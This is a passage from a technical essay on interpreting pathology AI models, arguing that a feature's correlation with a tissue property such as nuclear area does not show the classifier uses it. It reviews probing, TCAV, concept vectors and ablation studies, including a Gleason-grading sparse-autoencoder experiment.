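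The last step is to repeat the analysis at a hospital that had no part in the earlier steps. Howard and colleagues measured how much this affects predictions by keeping all patients from each hospital in the same fold. Across 58 clinical and genetic outcomes, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069 compared with ordinary cross-validation. Of the 56 outcomes that had been predictable, 20 no longer were. The AUC for ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, while predictions of tumor grade and estrogen receptor status, which have a clear basis in the tissue, lost little accuracy.

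Keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same fold can leave one fold with most of the positive cases. Howard and colleagues therefore used an optimization program to assign whole hospitals to folds and spread each outcome as evenly as possible. The program perfectly balanced 32 of the 58 outcomes. Howard and colleagues warn that the method can reject a true association that exists at only one hospital.

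To test a single feature, researchers would make every analysis choice, including what to adjust for, using the other hospitals' data, then compute one partial correlation at the new hospital. All its slides may share a stain and a scanner, but tumor fraction still varies between patients, so researchers would still need to adjust for it. They would also need about 400 patients there for a partial correlation of 0.14 to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. A hospital that contributes 40 slides could confirm only a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more.

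## Why a correlation does not show that the model uses the property

Suppose feature 17 correlates with mean nuclear area within every hospital, the correlation survives adjustment for tumor fraction and stain, and it recurs at a new hospital. This evidence concerns only the classifier's representation, so it does not show that nuclear size affects the grades the classifier outputs.

### From readable to used

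The step from one to the other usually goes unstated. Written out, the argument is:

1. Nuclear area is readable from the representation.
2. The last layer computes the output from the representation.
3. Therefore, the output depends on nuclear area.

Both premises can be true even if the conclusion is false. The first premise means that some weights v exist for which v·z predicts nuclear area. The conclusion is about different weights, w, which the last layer learned in training. For example, a representation might have two columns, nuclear area and stain darkness, to which the last layer gives weights of 0 and 1. A probe can predict nuclear area perfectly from the first column, even though changing that column has no effect on the score. Larger representations can change in many more ways without affecting the score. With 384 columns and one score, there are 383 perpendicular directions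 along which this is possible.

In pathology, the encoder is usually a frozen foundation model, so a probe's accuracy is fixed before anyone trains the classifier. If the size-based and the stain-based grader shared an encoder, a probe for nuclear area would reach the same R² for both, so the R² would not show which grader uses nuclear area.

The second premise, that the classifier receives the probed numbers, also needs checking. Many encoders compute one list of numbers for each small square of a tile and a separate summary list, the CLS token. If the classifier receives only the summary, a probe of the squares tests numbers that never reach the last layer. Le and colleagues predicted nuclear size from the four central squares of each patch. Anyone applying their result to a particular classifier should repeat the probe on the numbers that classifier receives.

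### Two exact cases

Let A be mean nuclear area and D stain darkness, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they correlate at 0.6, perhaps because the hospital that stains darkly also treats more advanced tumors. The classifier computes its score from the stain alone:

s = D, so r(s, A) = r(D, A) = 0.6.

Patients whose nuclei are one standard deviation larger have scores 0.6 higher on average. But nuclear size does not appear in the formula for the score, so enlarging every nucleus while keeping the stain fixed would not change the score. In this example, adjusting for stain would have revealed the problem if researchers had measured the stain accurately.

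In the second case, B is the area of the whole cell, rescaled in the same way, and it correlates with nuclear area at 0.9. The score is

s = A − B/0.9.

It is high when the nucleus is large for its cell, much like the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm that pathologists look at. Its covariance with nuclear area is

Cov(s, A) = 1 − 0.9/0.9 = 0,

so the correlation is zero, although A has a weight of 1. The variance of the score is 1 + 1/0.81 − 2 = 0.235, which gives a standard deviation of 0.48. Enlarging the nuclei by one standard deviation inside cells of unchanged size therefore raises the score by about two of its own standard deviations. A researcher who screened descriptors by correlation would have discarded the one with this effect.

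Correlation with a property is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the model to use that property. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near cancellation can be almost as misleading. The score s = A − B correlates with nuclear area at only 0.22, so the two share 5 percent of their variance. Training can easily produce such differences to cancel out unwanted variation, as in Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example.

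### Language experiments that separate reading from use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed networks for properties that could not help them with their task. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, the researchers kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs of mixed tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

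The probes' accuracy hardly changed. With one network, they identified tense with 82.9 percent accuracy after mixed training and 82.8 percent after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50 percent. Across four networks and three properties, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.0.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent in one network. A pathology encoder also carries over information from its pretraining. Feature 983, which followed cell density in Foroughi pour and colleagues' study, even came from a network that had never been trained on tissue.

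Pretraining is only part of the explanation. In an artificial task, the networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes could still identify which strings contained a c far more often than chance. These experiments show that a probe can detect a property that the network does not use, but they do not show whether the networks trained on mixed tenses used tense.

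In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property. They removed the property from the representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words, and measured how its output changed. To remove a property such as part of speech, they fitted a linear classifier for it, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly.

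| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
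| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but the model does not use. A probe identified them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, yet deleting them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Deleting the coarse part of speech reduced it by about 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions.

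Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for the prediction, but the evidence for this is weaker. The deletion removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. Their finding that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance also rests on weak evidence, because they tested only six properties, and a rank correlation across six must reach about 0.89 to be significant.

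Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. With that word hidden, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. Similarly, a pathology encoder's information on nuclear size might matter to a grader but not to a classifier that detects necrosis.

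### The same split in an image model

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what could be decoded from a vision transformer's internal values and what affected its output. Most current pathology encoders are vision transformers. The model counted black squares and rectangles in simple artificial images. They copied internal values from its run on an image with two objects into its run on an image with one object, and recorded whether the count changed.

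In the last layers, a probe could predict the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the image squares that contained objects, but copying those squares' values did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe predicted the count poorly from the same squares, but copying their values could change the answer from 1 to 2. The CLS token held the count by the middle layers but affected the answer only near the end of the network.

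The design explains part of this. If the output layer receives only the CLS token, the other values in the last layer cannot affect the output. A value can also affect a total without predicting it. For example, one tile of 500 contributes to a patient's grade score, but nobody could predict the patient's tumor fraction from that tile alone. The study is small, with one trained network and 20 image pairs, but it gives a reason not to equate low probe accuracy with a lack of influence.

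### Patient characteristics in chest X-rays

The same dispute arises in medical imaging, where it matters more than in a counting task. Researchers can predict a patient's recorded race from networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, which raised the fear that the networks' diagnoses depend on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined this inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients. They froze several networks and trained a new last layer on each to predict race.

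| Training of the frozen network | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned to diagnose by race. Yet race could be predicted as accurately from its features as from the disease model's. The score of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that the disease model learned anything about race from its training on disease.

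Glocker and colleagues then looked for race in the main directions of variation and in the disease scores, and found no strong evidence that the model used it. They are cautious about this result because the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) differed significantly between Black patients and the other two groups, and a visual inspection could have missed weak effects. As in the two exact cases, neither different nor equal scores between groups would show whether the model uses race.

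In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both the encoding and the linear use of 24 patient attributes across ten findings and six frozen encoders. To measure linear use, they subtracted the part of each feature column that a linear regression on the attribute could predict, retrained the classifier, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

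| Attribute | How well a probe predicts it (AUC) | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three attributes, the one easiest to read from the representations mattered least. However, a retrained classifier can make up for a lost attribute with other columns, so a small loss means that the attribute's linear trace is dispensable, though the original classifier might still have given it some weight. After the removal, a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the representations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

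Researchers disagree about whether encoding such attributes makes a model unfair. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that it leads to gaps between groups of patients. Kim and colleagues found an average AUC gap of 0.069 between racial groups, and removing linearly encoded information about race barely changed it. Their result suggests that a model can perform unequally without any linear use of race, so an audit has to measure the performance gap directly.

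### Breast lesions that the encoder separates and the classifier confuses

The pathology literature has few direct comparisons of this kind. One is Grisi and colleagues' prostate experiment, in which the medical center was a shortcut.

In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) trained slide classifiers with attention pooling on four frozen encoders to distinguish seven types of breast tissue. One of these, atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), lies between harmless overgrowth and early cancer. The classifiers correctly classified only 22 percent of the ADH slides and labeled 35 percent benign.

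The researchers tested whether the representation lacked the information or the classifiers failed to find the lesion, which typically covered a tiny part of the slide. They first gave the trained classifier only the tiles inside the lesions that pathologists had outlined. They then trained new, simple classifiers, one for each pair of categories, on the average representation of the outlined regions. For the four decisions that involve atypical tissue, the new classifiers raised the AUC by a further 0.06 to 0.29. The encoders had captured differences that the slide classifiers did not use, even when given only tiles from the lesion.

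Measured descriptors of nuclei and tissue architecture separated ADH from harmless overgrowth with an AUC of 0.77, but adding them to the representation did not improve performance. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the representation already contains what these descriptors measure. If so, a probe or a correlation could have found relevant morphology in the encoder, and a researcher might have concluded that the slide classifier used it. But deleting the lesion from ADH slides did not lower the classifier's output, while deleting it from slides of ductal carcinoma in situ did.

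Some of the gain in this comparison must come from training a separate classifier for each pair, because a single classifier for all seven categories, trained on the same outlined regions, improved only one of the four decisions. Because the study tested whole lesions, it does not show which individual property went unused.

### What the correlation is still good for

This argument may be too strong, because information that can be read from a model's features often does affect its predictions. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), for example, reports that pathology features reveal which institution a slide came from. It also reports that performance dropped on almost all tasks outside the training distribution, and attributes the drop to this information. Interventions also take too much work to test 607 descriptors on every feature.

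Correlation works reasonably well for choosing candidate properties, especially if the property is also associated with the label. In Kim and colleagues' data, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained 50.6 percent of the variation in how much performance the classifier lost when they removed the attribute. How well a probe could predict the attribute explained less than 1 percent more. For a tumor grader, this suggests starting with descriptors that a probe can predict and that are related to grade. The second exact case is a reason to add a few descriptors that pathologists consider important, whatever their correlation.

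Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. With mean pooling and a linear last layer, the classifier's score is one of the weighted sums that a linear probe could learn, so it cannot correlate with nuclear area more strongly than the best possible linear probe does. If that probe has an R² of 0.02, the score's correlation with nuclear area can be at most √0.02 ≈ 0.14. Researchers can trust a failed probe only if the measurements are reliable, there are enough patients, and the same procedure succeeds with another descriptor, such as cell density.

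A failed probe is evidence against simple linear use of a property, but it does not rule it out. Suppose a representation has a single column equal to A − B/0.9, where A is nuclear area and B is cell area. A linear probe for nuclear area fails completely because the column's correlation with nuclear area is zero, but a score computed from that column still rises when the nuclei grow. Probing for the part of nuclear area that cell area does not predict would reveal the connection, with a correlation of 0.9. Elazar and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to find, as do Glocker and colleagues when they call a successful probe a necessary condition for use.

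If the last layer is linear and pooling is a plain average, researchers can tell whether the score depends on feature 17 from the feature's weight, w₁₇, without relying on correlations. Raising the feature by δ in every tile changes the score by exactly w₁₇ · δ, so if the weight is zero, the classifier does not use the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is 0.5 and the standard deviation across slides is 2 for the feature and 4 for the score. Raising the feature by one standard deviation then adds 1 to the score, a quarter of the score's standard deviation. With attention pooling, the feature can also change the weights of the tiles, so researchers need gradients or ablation.

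But this calculation concerns feature 17, not nuclear area. Even if the classifier uses the feature and the feature correlates with nuclear area, the feature may respond to tumor fraction instead. In that case, enlarging the nuclei would change nothing. Testing whether nuclear area affects the feature requires changing the nuclei themselves, as *CPathOGen* (2026) does in generated images.

### Wording for a report

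A correlation establishes that two quantities varied together in the patients examined, with a certain strength and uncertainty. For the constructed example, whose numbers are all invented, a report could say:

Across 200 patients, feature 17 correlated with mean nuclear area at 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.60). After adjustment for tumor fraction, the correlation was 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27).

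For a successful probe, it could say:

A linear probe fitted on 150 patients predicted mean nuclear area in tiles from 50 other patients with an R² of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a probe given only the average colors. The representation therefore contains linear information, beyond those colors, about nuclear area or something that varies with it.

Either statement should come with a third:

> The study did not change nuclear area or feature 17, so it does not establish whether the grade score depends on either.

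"Associated with" and "predictable from" accurately describe such results, but a correlation does not justify "detects", "relies on" or "is driven by", because these terms make claims about what would happen if the nuclei or the feature changed.

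## Testing whether the output depends on a feature inside the model

If a model uses mean pooling and a linear last layer, a feature's weight gives its effect on the score. Most classifiers have attention pooling or several layers between a feature and the output, so researchers have to measure the effect. They can calculate how steeply the output rises when the internal values move slightly in a given direction, or delete a feature and rerun the rest of the model.

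### The slope of the output along a property

To calculate a slope, researchers need a direction that represents the property. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from 2017, finds one by comparing two groups of images. Researchers collect images with the property, such as large nuclei, and images without it. They run both groups through the network and fit a linear classifier to the internal values z at one layer. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points from one group toward the other. The sensitivity of the output f for an image x is the slope along v:

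S(x) = v · ∂f/∂z = v₁ · ∂f/∂z₁ + … + v_d · ∂f/∂z_d.

Each term ∂f/∂zⱼ is the change in the output per unit change in column j. A positive S means a small step toward "large nuclei" raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive, so a direction with no consistent effect should score about 0.5.

Nuclear area is a quantity, and dividing nuclei into "large" and "not large" throws information away. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the classifier with a regression. They fit a linear probe for the measured property and use its weights as v. They also proposed a second summary of the sensitivities:

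Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S).

R² measures how well the probe predicts the property. Br is positive if more of the property raises the output and negative if more of it lowers the output. The researchers then divide all Br values by the largest absolute Br value, so the strongest property always scores 1 or −1.

### Nuclear texture in a lymph node classifier

Graziani and colleagues tested a ResNet101 network pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. They retrained it on more than 40,000 patches from the Camelyon lymph node slides to separate tumor from other tissue, and it reached 92 percent accuracy. To measure tissue properties, they took 300 patches from the breast slides of a different collection, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei by hand. They computed six descriptors from these patches: average nuclear area, eccentricity, the Euler number (objects minus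 holes) and three Haralick texture features. They then calculated sensitivities on 300 Camelyon patches.

Texture contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast tended to push the output toward "tumor". The researchers note that pathologists also treat unusually dark nuclei as a sign of malignancy. Haralick correlation, which is high when neighboring pixels resemble each other, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. Angular second moment, another texture feature, is high for uniform texture. *Concept attribution*, a 2020 follow-up by Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, gives scores for four of the properties.

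| | Nuclear area | Contrast | Angular second moment | Haralick correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Br | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −1 |

The texture results may be a single finding. Blurring an image makes neighboring pixels more alike, which lowers contrast and raises correlation. A network that simply responded to sharp detail inside the nuclei would produce opposite signs for contrast and correlation, as in the table.

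For nuclear area, a TCAV score of 0.34 means that larger nuclei lowered the tumor output in most patches, but the positive Br means that they raised it on average. Both can be true, for example if 34 of 100 patches had a sensitivity of +3 and the other 66 had −1, which would give a TCAV score of 0.34 and a mean of +0.36. Reporting only one of the scores would hide the variation between patches, and a histogram of the sensitivities would be more useful than either score.

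Neither score measures how large an effect is. TCAV counts signs. Br was meant to include magnitude, but dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels it: if every sensitivity for one property were ten times larger, its Br would be the same. The problem is worst at the layer just before a logistic output, where the sensitivity is

S(x) = f(1 − f)(w · v),

with w the weights of the last layer. Only the factor f(1 − f) differs between images, and it is the same for every property. The ratio of mean to standard deviation then has the same size for all properties, and Br ranks them by R² alone, which measures how readable they are. TCAV can only be 0 or 1 at this layer, because w · v has one sign for all images.

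A Br near zero is inconclusive when the probe for that property is unreliable, as it was for eccentricity. Eccentricity correlated with the network's output at −0.146, which Graziani and colleagues report as significant, but its Br did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.30). The probe had a low and unstable R², so the researchers had no reliable direction along which to calculate a slope, and they suspect that the direction was random. The test therefore failed to show whether eccentricity affects the output or only varies with it.

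The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers repeated the calculation 30 times and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5 for TCAV or from 0 for Br. A small p-value means that the average differed by more than variation between repetitions would be likely to produce. It doesn't account for the choice of patients, and with enough repetitions even a tiny deviation would be significant.

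### Was R² measured on new patches?

The answer matters because the first study used a layer's internal values without averaging them over the image. For a patch 224 pixels wide, a ResNet101 has about 800,000 such values after its first layer and about 100,000 in its last group of layers. With so many more inputs than patches, R² on the fitted patches would be 1 for every property.

The published R² values more likely come from held-out patches than from the patches used for fitting. The 2018 paper says that the researchers computed R² for all patches over several reruns and does not describe a held-out set. But its average R² for the Euler number was almost zero, which an exact fit to the same patches could not produce. The follow-up states that R² measures prediction on unseen data, and in its experiments with handwritten digits, random values gave an R² of zero or less, as they should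 on held-out images. However, it also lists an adjusted R² calculated with all 300 patches, which is inconsistent because that correction is designed for scores on fitted data. Neither paper mentions keeping patches from one slide together, so the values could still be higher than they would be for new patients.

Averaging each feature map over the image, as mean pooling does for tiles, greatly reduces the number of inputs to the probe. In the deepest layer listed, R² for nuclear area rose from 0.46 without pooling to 0.52 with average pooling and 0.60 with maximum pooling. For the angular second moment, it rose from 0.50 to 0.62 and 0.70. Even with maximum pooling, the probe for area leaves 40 percent of the variance unexplained. If the probe's direction represents area poorly, the slope along it is also a poor measure of how the output depends on area.

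### Directions that mix properties

A direction can predict the property it was fitted to and still represent a different one. Graziani and colleagues tested a network on handwritten zeros and ones. Ones are long and thin, while zeros are round with a longer outline. The directions for eccentricity and perimeter both had an R² of 0.91, but the angle between them was 174 degrees, so they were nearly opposite. Their Br scores were 0.92 and −0.92. The researchers conclude that higher eccentricity pushes the prediction toward "one" and a longer perimeter pushes it toward "zero". Because the two directions lie on nearly the same line, the scores cannot show which property the network uses, or whether it responds to a third property that separates the digits.

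Noise and unrelated properties can bend a direction too, because a probe's weights are a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, examined what this does to TCAV. They propose using the pattern instead, calculated from the measured property y:

aⱼ = Cov(zⱼ, y) / Var(y).

For a property that is only present or absent, the pattern points from the average image without it to the average image with it.

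The researchers compared both kinds of direction with a known answer by inserting a timestamp into skin images, or changing the brightness of hand X-rays, and recording how the network's internal values changed. The pattern was closer to the true direction in every layer they tested, although the classifier's weights separated the two groups of images better. They also trained three networks on computer-generated birds whose species depended on a single part, such as the wings or the beak, while all other parts were random. The networks had to use that part, so TCAV should have been 0 or 1. It was for all three networks when calculated with patterns, but for only one when calculated with classifier weights. Noise in the weights also reversed the sign for some species.

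The choice of direction also matters when researchers try to remove a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp. In the VGG16 network, the timestamp's share of the explanation heatmap fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when the penalty used the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when it used four kinds of classifier weights. In ResNet18, the share started at 0.30, and neither method changed it much.

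Patterns are not always the better choice, because they include everything that correlates with the property. The next table uses two invented representations, each with two columns built from nuclear area A and stain darkness D. A and D each have a variance of 1. The grader's score is D for both representations, so enlarging the nuclei doesn't change it.

| Columns of the representation | Correlation of A and D | Slope along the probe's weights | Slope along the pattern | True effect of larger nuclei |
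|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + D and D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier case of features 17 and 40. The probe's direction includes a decrease in stain, so the score appears to fall as nuclei grow. The pattern avoids this error. In the second row, the probe's direction is correct, but the pattern includes stain because patients with darkly stained tissue have larger nuclei, so the score appears to depend on nuclear area.

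For a linear last layer, the slope along the pattern is

w · a = Cov(s, y) / Var(y),

which is simply the slope of a regression of the score on the property. The calculation looks like a test of the model's inner workings, but it adds nothing to the correlation between score and property. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated properties to future work. In pathology, where nuclear size, stain and tumor fraction vary together, that is the usual case. Calculating the slope along both directions costs little, and a large difference between them is a warning that the property is entangled with others.

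*Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* tested a skin tumor classifier with a method that automatically groups similar image regions and treats each group as a concept. Two groups had a TCAV score of 1.0. One contained nuclei in tumor tissue and favored melanoma, while the other contained nuclei in the tissue around the tumor and favored other tumors. From this comparison, the study infers that the network relies on the texture of the surrounding area as well as on the shape of nuclei. This interpretation goes beyond the scores, because the regions in each group also share cell density and color, and a direction fitted to whole regions includes all of these properties.

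### Deleting, averaging and copying

A slope describes the effect of a very small change. If a network already gives a patch a 99 percent probability of being tumor, the factor f(1 − f) is about 25 times smaller than at 50 percent, so the output appears insensitive to the properties that may have produced that high probability. Completely removing a feature avoids this problem.

There are several ways to do it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three replacements for an internal value z:

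- Zero ablation sets z to 0.
- Mean ablation sets z to its average over a dataset.
- Interchange ablation sets z to the value it has for another input.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. In the constructed example, feature 17 has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the score has a standard deviation of 4. Suppose the feature's average is 10. Setting it to zero lowers the average score by 5, more than one standard deviation, and most grades drop. Setting it to its average leaves the average score unchanged and typically moves an individual patient's score by about 1. Zero ablation therefore makes the feature look essential, although the feature contributes little to the differences between patients. Mean ablation is the better choice for an ordinary column, but zero is a natural value for a sparse feature, which is already zero in most tiles.

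Copying in a feature's value from another input tests whether that value is sufficient to change the output, whereas deleting the feature tests whether it is necessary. In a network that classifies sounds, Cirillo and colleagues copied the output of one component in the first block from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed. Copying the matching component in the second or third block had the same effect. Each component was therefore sufficient to change the answer, but the experiment does not show that any of them was necessary. Likewise, a grader could change its grade when a value of feature 17 is copied in, yet give the same grade when the feature is deleted.

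With thousands of features, rerunning the model for each one takes a long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slopes:

change in output ≈ ∂f/∂z · (new z − old z).

The estimate requires running the model once on each of the two inputs and calculating the slopes once. It is exact for a linear last layer. Otherwise it has the same weakness as any slope, so researchers should use it to choose candidate features and then test those by actually removing them.

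With attention pooling, removing a feature can change both a tile's contribution and the weight that tile gets. Running the removal a second time with the attention weights held at their original values separates these two effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slide has a tumor tile that contributes 10 before weighting and a stroma tile that contributes 0, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 9. Removing feature 17 lowers the tumor tile's contribution to 9 and changes both weights to 0.5, so the score falls to 4.5. With the original weights, it falls only to 8.1. The feature's direct contribution therefore accounts for 0.9 of the 4.5 drop and the change in attention for the other 3.6, which means the classifier in this example uses feature 17 mainly to find the tumor.

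### Gleason grades without the named features

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) reports one of the most direct removal tests in pathology. Gleason grading sorts prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. Pattern 3 has separate, well-formed glands. Pattern 4 includes poorly formed glands, fused glands, and cribriform glands, which have many holes. In pattern 5, the cells form cords or solid groups, or the tumor has dead tissue in the middle (comedonecrosis).

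The system begins with the encoder UNI2-h, which computes 1,536 numbers for each square of tissue 32 microns wide. A sparse autoencoder turns these into 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active in a square. The researchers first trained the autoencoder on 4,048 biopsy slides without pattern names. They then trained it further on 812 small tissue cores in which three pathologists had each outlined gland patterns. In this stage, the system had to predict what share of the pathologists had marked each pattern, with a penalty for using many features. A feature received a pattern's name if the system still used it to predict that pattern at the end of training.

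The researchers named 69 features this way. They then trained a grading network to recognize the Gleason patterns from all 2,048 features. To test whether the network depended on the named features, they set those features to zero, left everything else unchanged and counted how many squares the network still assigned to each pattern. For comparison, they repeated the test with each of 20 random sets of unnamed features, all the same size as the named set and with similar activation frequencies.

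| Removed set | Features | Change in matching calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets | Change in matching calls, all 506 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% | −97.6% |
| Pattern 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% | −48.7% |
| Pattern 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% | −89.9% |

The named features clearly matter to this network. They ranked first out of 21 sets, which gives a p-value of about 0.048, the lowest possible with only 20 random sets, but the size of the gap is more convincing than the rank.

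About half of the pattern 4 calls did not change. The researchers suggest that unnamed features contain the rest of the evidence, which is plausible because pattern 4 is the most varied of the three patterns. One of its forms, glomeruloid glands, had too few annotations for its own set.

The grader lost little accuracy by using the sparse features. Its average Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the reference areas, was 0.728, compared with 0.742 for the same kind of network using UNI2-h's output directly. On biopsies from another hospital, the sparse version did better on patterns 4 and 5.

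However, the result applies to this system, not to graders in general. The second stage of training concentrated information about glands in a few features before they reached the grading network. A grader that uses UNI2-h's output directly might rely on the same glands through hundreds of columns, or rely on something else. The maps of five of the six named patterns stayed almost the same over seven training runs, three of which used a newly trained autoencoder, but the researchers did the removals in only one run.

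### Are the random sets a fair comparison?

Two features can be active equally often and still differ greatly in strength. The named features make up 3.4 percent of all features, but in squares that the network called tumor, they typically accounted for 42 percent of all activation. That is about 0.6 percent per named feature, roughly 20 times the 0.03 percent per unnamed one. Matching the random sets to the named sets on frequency should have narrowed this difference, but the study does not report how much activation the random sets carried. Deleting a named set probably changed the network's input far more than deleting a random one, and a larger change would disturb the output more, whatever the features represent.

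The random features may also have been active in different tissue from the named features. Typically, only 12 percent of a named feature's activation was outside tumor. A random feature that is active just as often might respond to muscle or benign glands instead, and removing it would then hardly affect the squares in question.

A difference in strength alone cannot easily explain the whole result, though. When the researchers removed the features for well-formed glands, pattern 3 calls nearly disappeared, while pattern 4 calls rose by 52 percent and pattern 5 calls by 19 percent. General damage to the input could well have reduced all three. The increases are consistent with a network in which well-formed glands count against patterns 4 and 5. The pattern 5 result is less certain because removing one random set of features increased those calls by 31 percent, so they respond strongly even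 to irrelevant changes.

A better control would use random sets with the same total activation within tumor as the named sets. This may be impossible with the same number of features, since few unnamed features are likely to be as strong. Researchers could instead weaken the named features rather than delete them. If a named set has four times as much activation as a random set, reducing it by a quarter removes as much activation as deleting the random set, so researchers can compare the two effects. They could also use named features as controls for each other by removing the pattern 3 features from squares with pattern 5, and the pattern 5 features from squares with pattern 3.

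A feature's name may also not match the tissue it responds to. Removing just the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65 percent of the pattern 5 calls, so the network depends on those features. But the test gives little reason to think that it depends on comedonecrosis itself, because only one of the five was more closely linked to comedonecrosis than to any other gland pattern, and most of the five are also in the set for cords. All 16 features for well-formed glands were most closely linked to the pattern in their name, so it is much safer to infer that the network depends on that tissue when removing them changes its output.

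### How a removal can mislead

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, mostly of language models, and describe several errors that apply equally to image models. One arises when researchers add a sparse autoencoder to a finished classifier. The autoencoder never rebuilds the representation perfectly, so replacing the original with an edited reconstruction removes both the feature and everything that the autoencoder failed to capture. The solution is to subtract only the feature's own contribution:

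new z = z − fⱼdⱼ,

where fⱼ is the feature's activation and dⱼ is its direction in the decoder. The Gleason grader avoids this error because it reads the sparse features themselves. For other classifiers, a simple check is to insert the reconstruction without editing it and see how far the score moves.

Removing a feature can also create a combination of values that never occurs in real tissue. If a square of pattern 3 loses all its gland features but keeps those for tumor nuclei and stroma, the grading network receives an input unlike anything in its training data. Its output may then reflect the unusual input more than the lack of glands. Replacing a feature's value with one from a similar real tile is safer than setting it to zero. In the constructed example, researchers could replace the value of feature 17 in a tile from a high-grade tumor with its value from a tile with similar stain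 and cell density but smaller nuclei.

Backup features cause the opposite error, making a feature that the model uses appear unimportant. Suppose a score equals the larger of feature 17 and feature 40, and both are 3 in a certain tile. Removing either one leaves the score at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested features one at a time would discard both. This is a good reason to remove groups of related features, as in the Gleason study, before declaring any of them irrelevant.

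An edit can even change the output through a route that the model never normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from work on language models that we can reproduce with two columns. The first column is 1 for tiles with large nuclei and −1 for tiles with small ones, but it doesn't affect the score. The second column is 0 for every real tile, and the score equals its value. The score is therefore 0 for every real tile, regardless of nuclear size.

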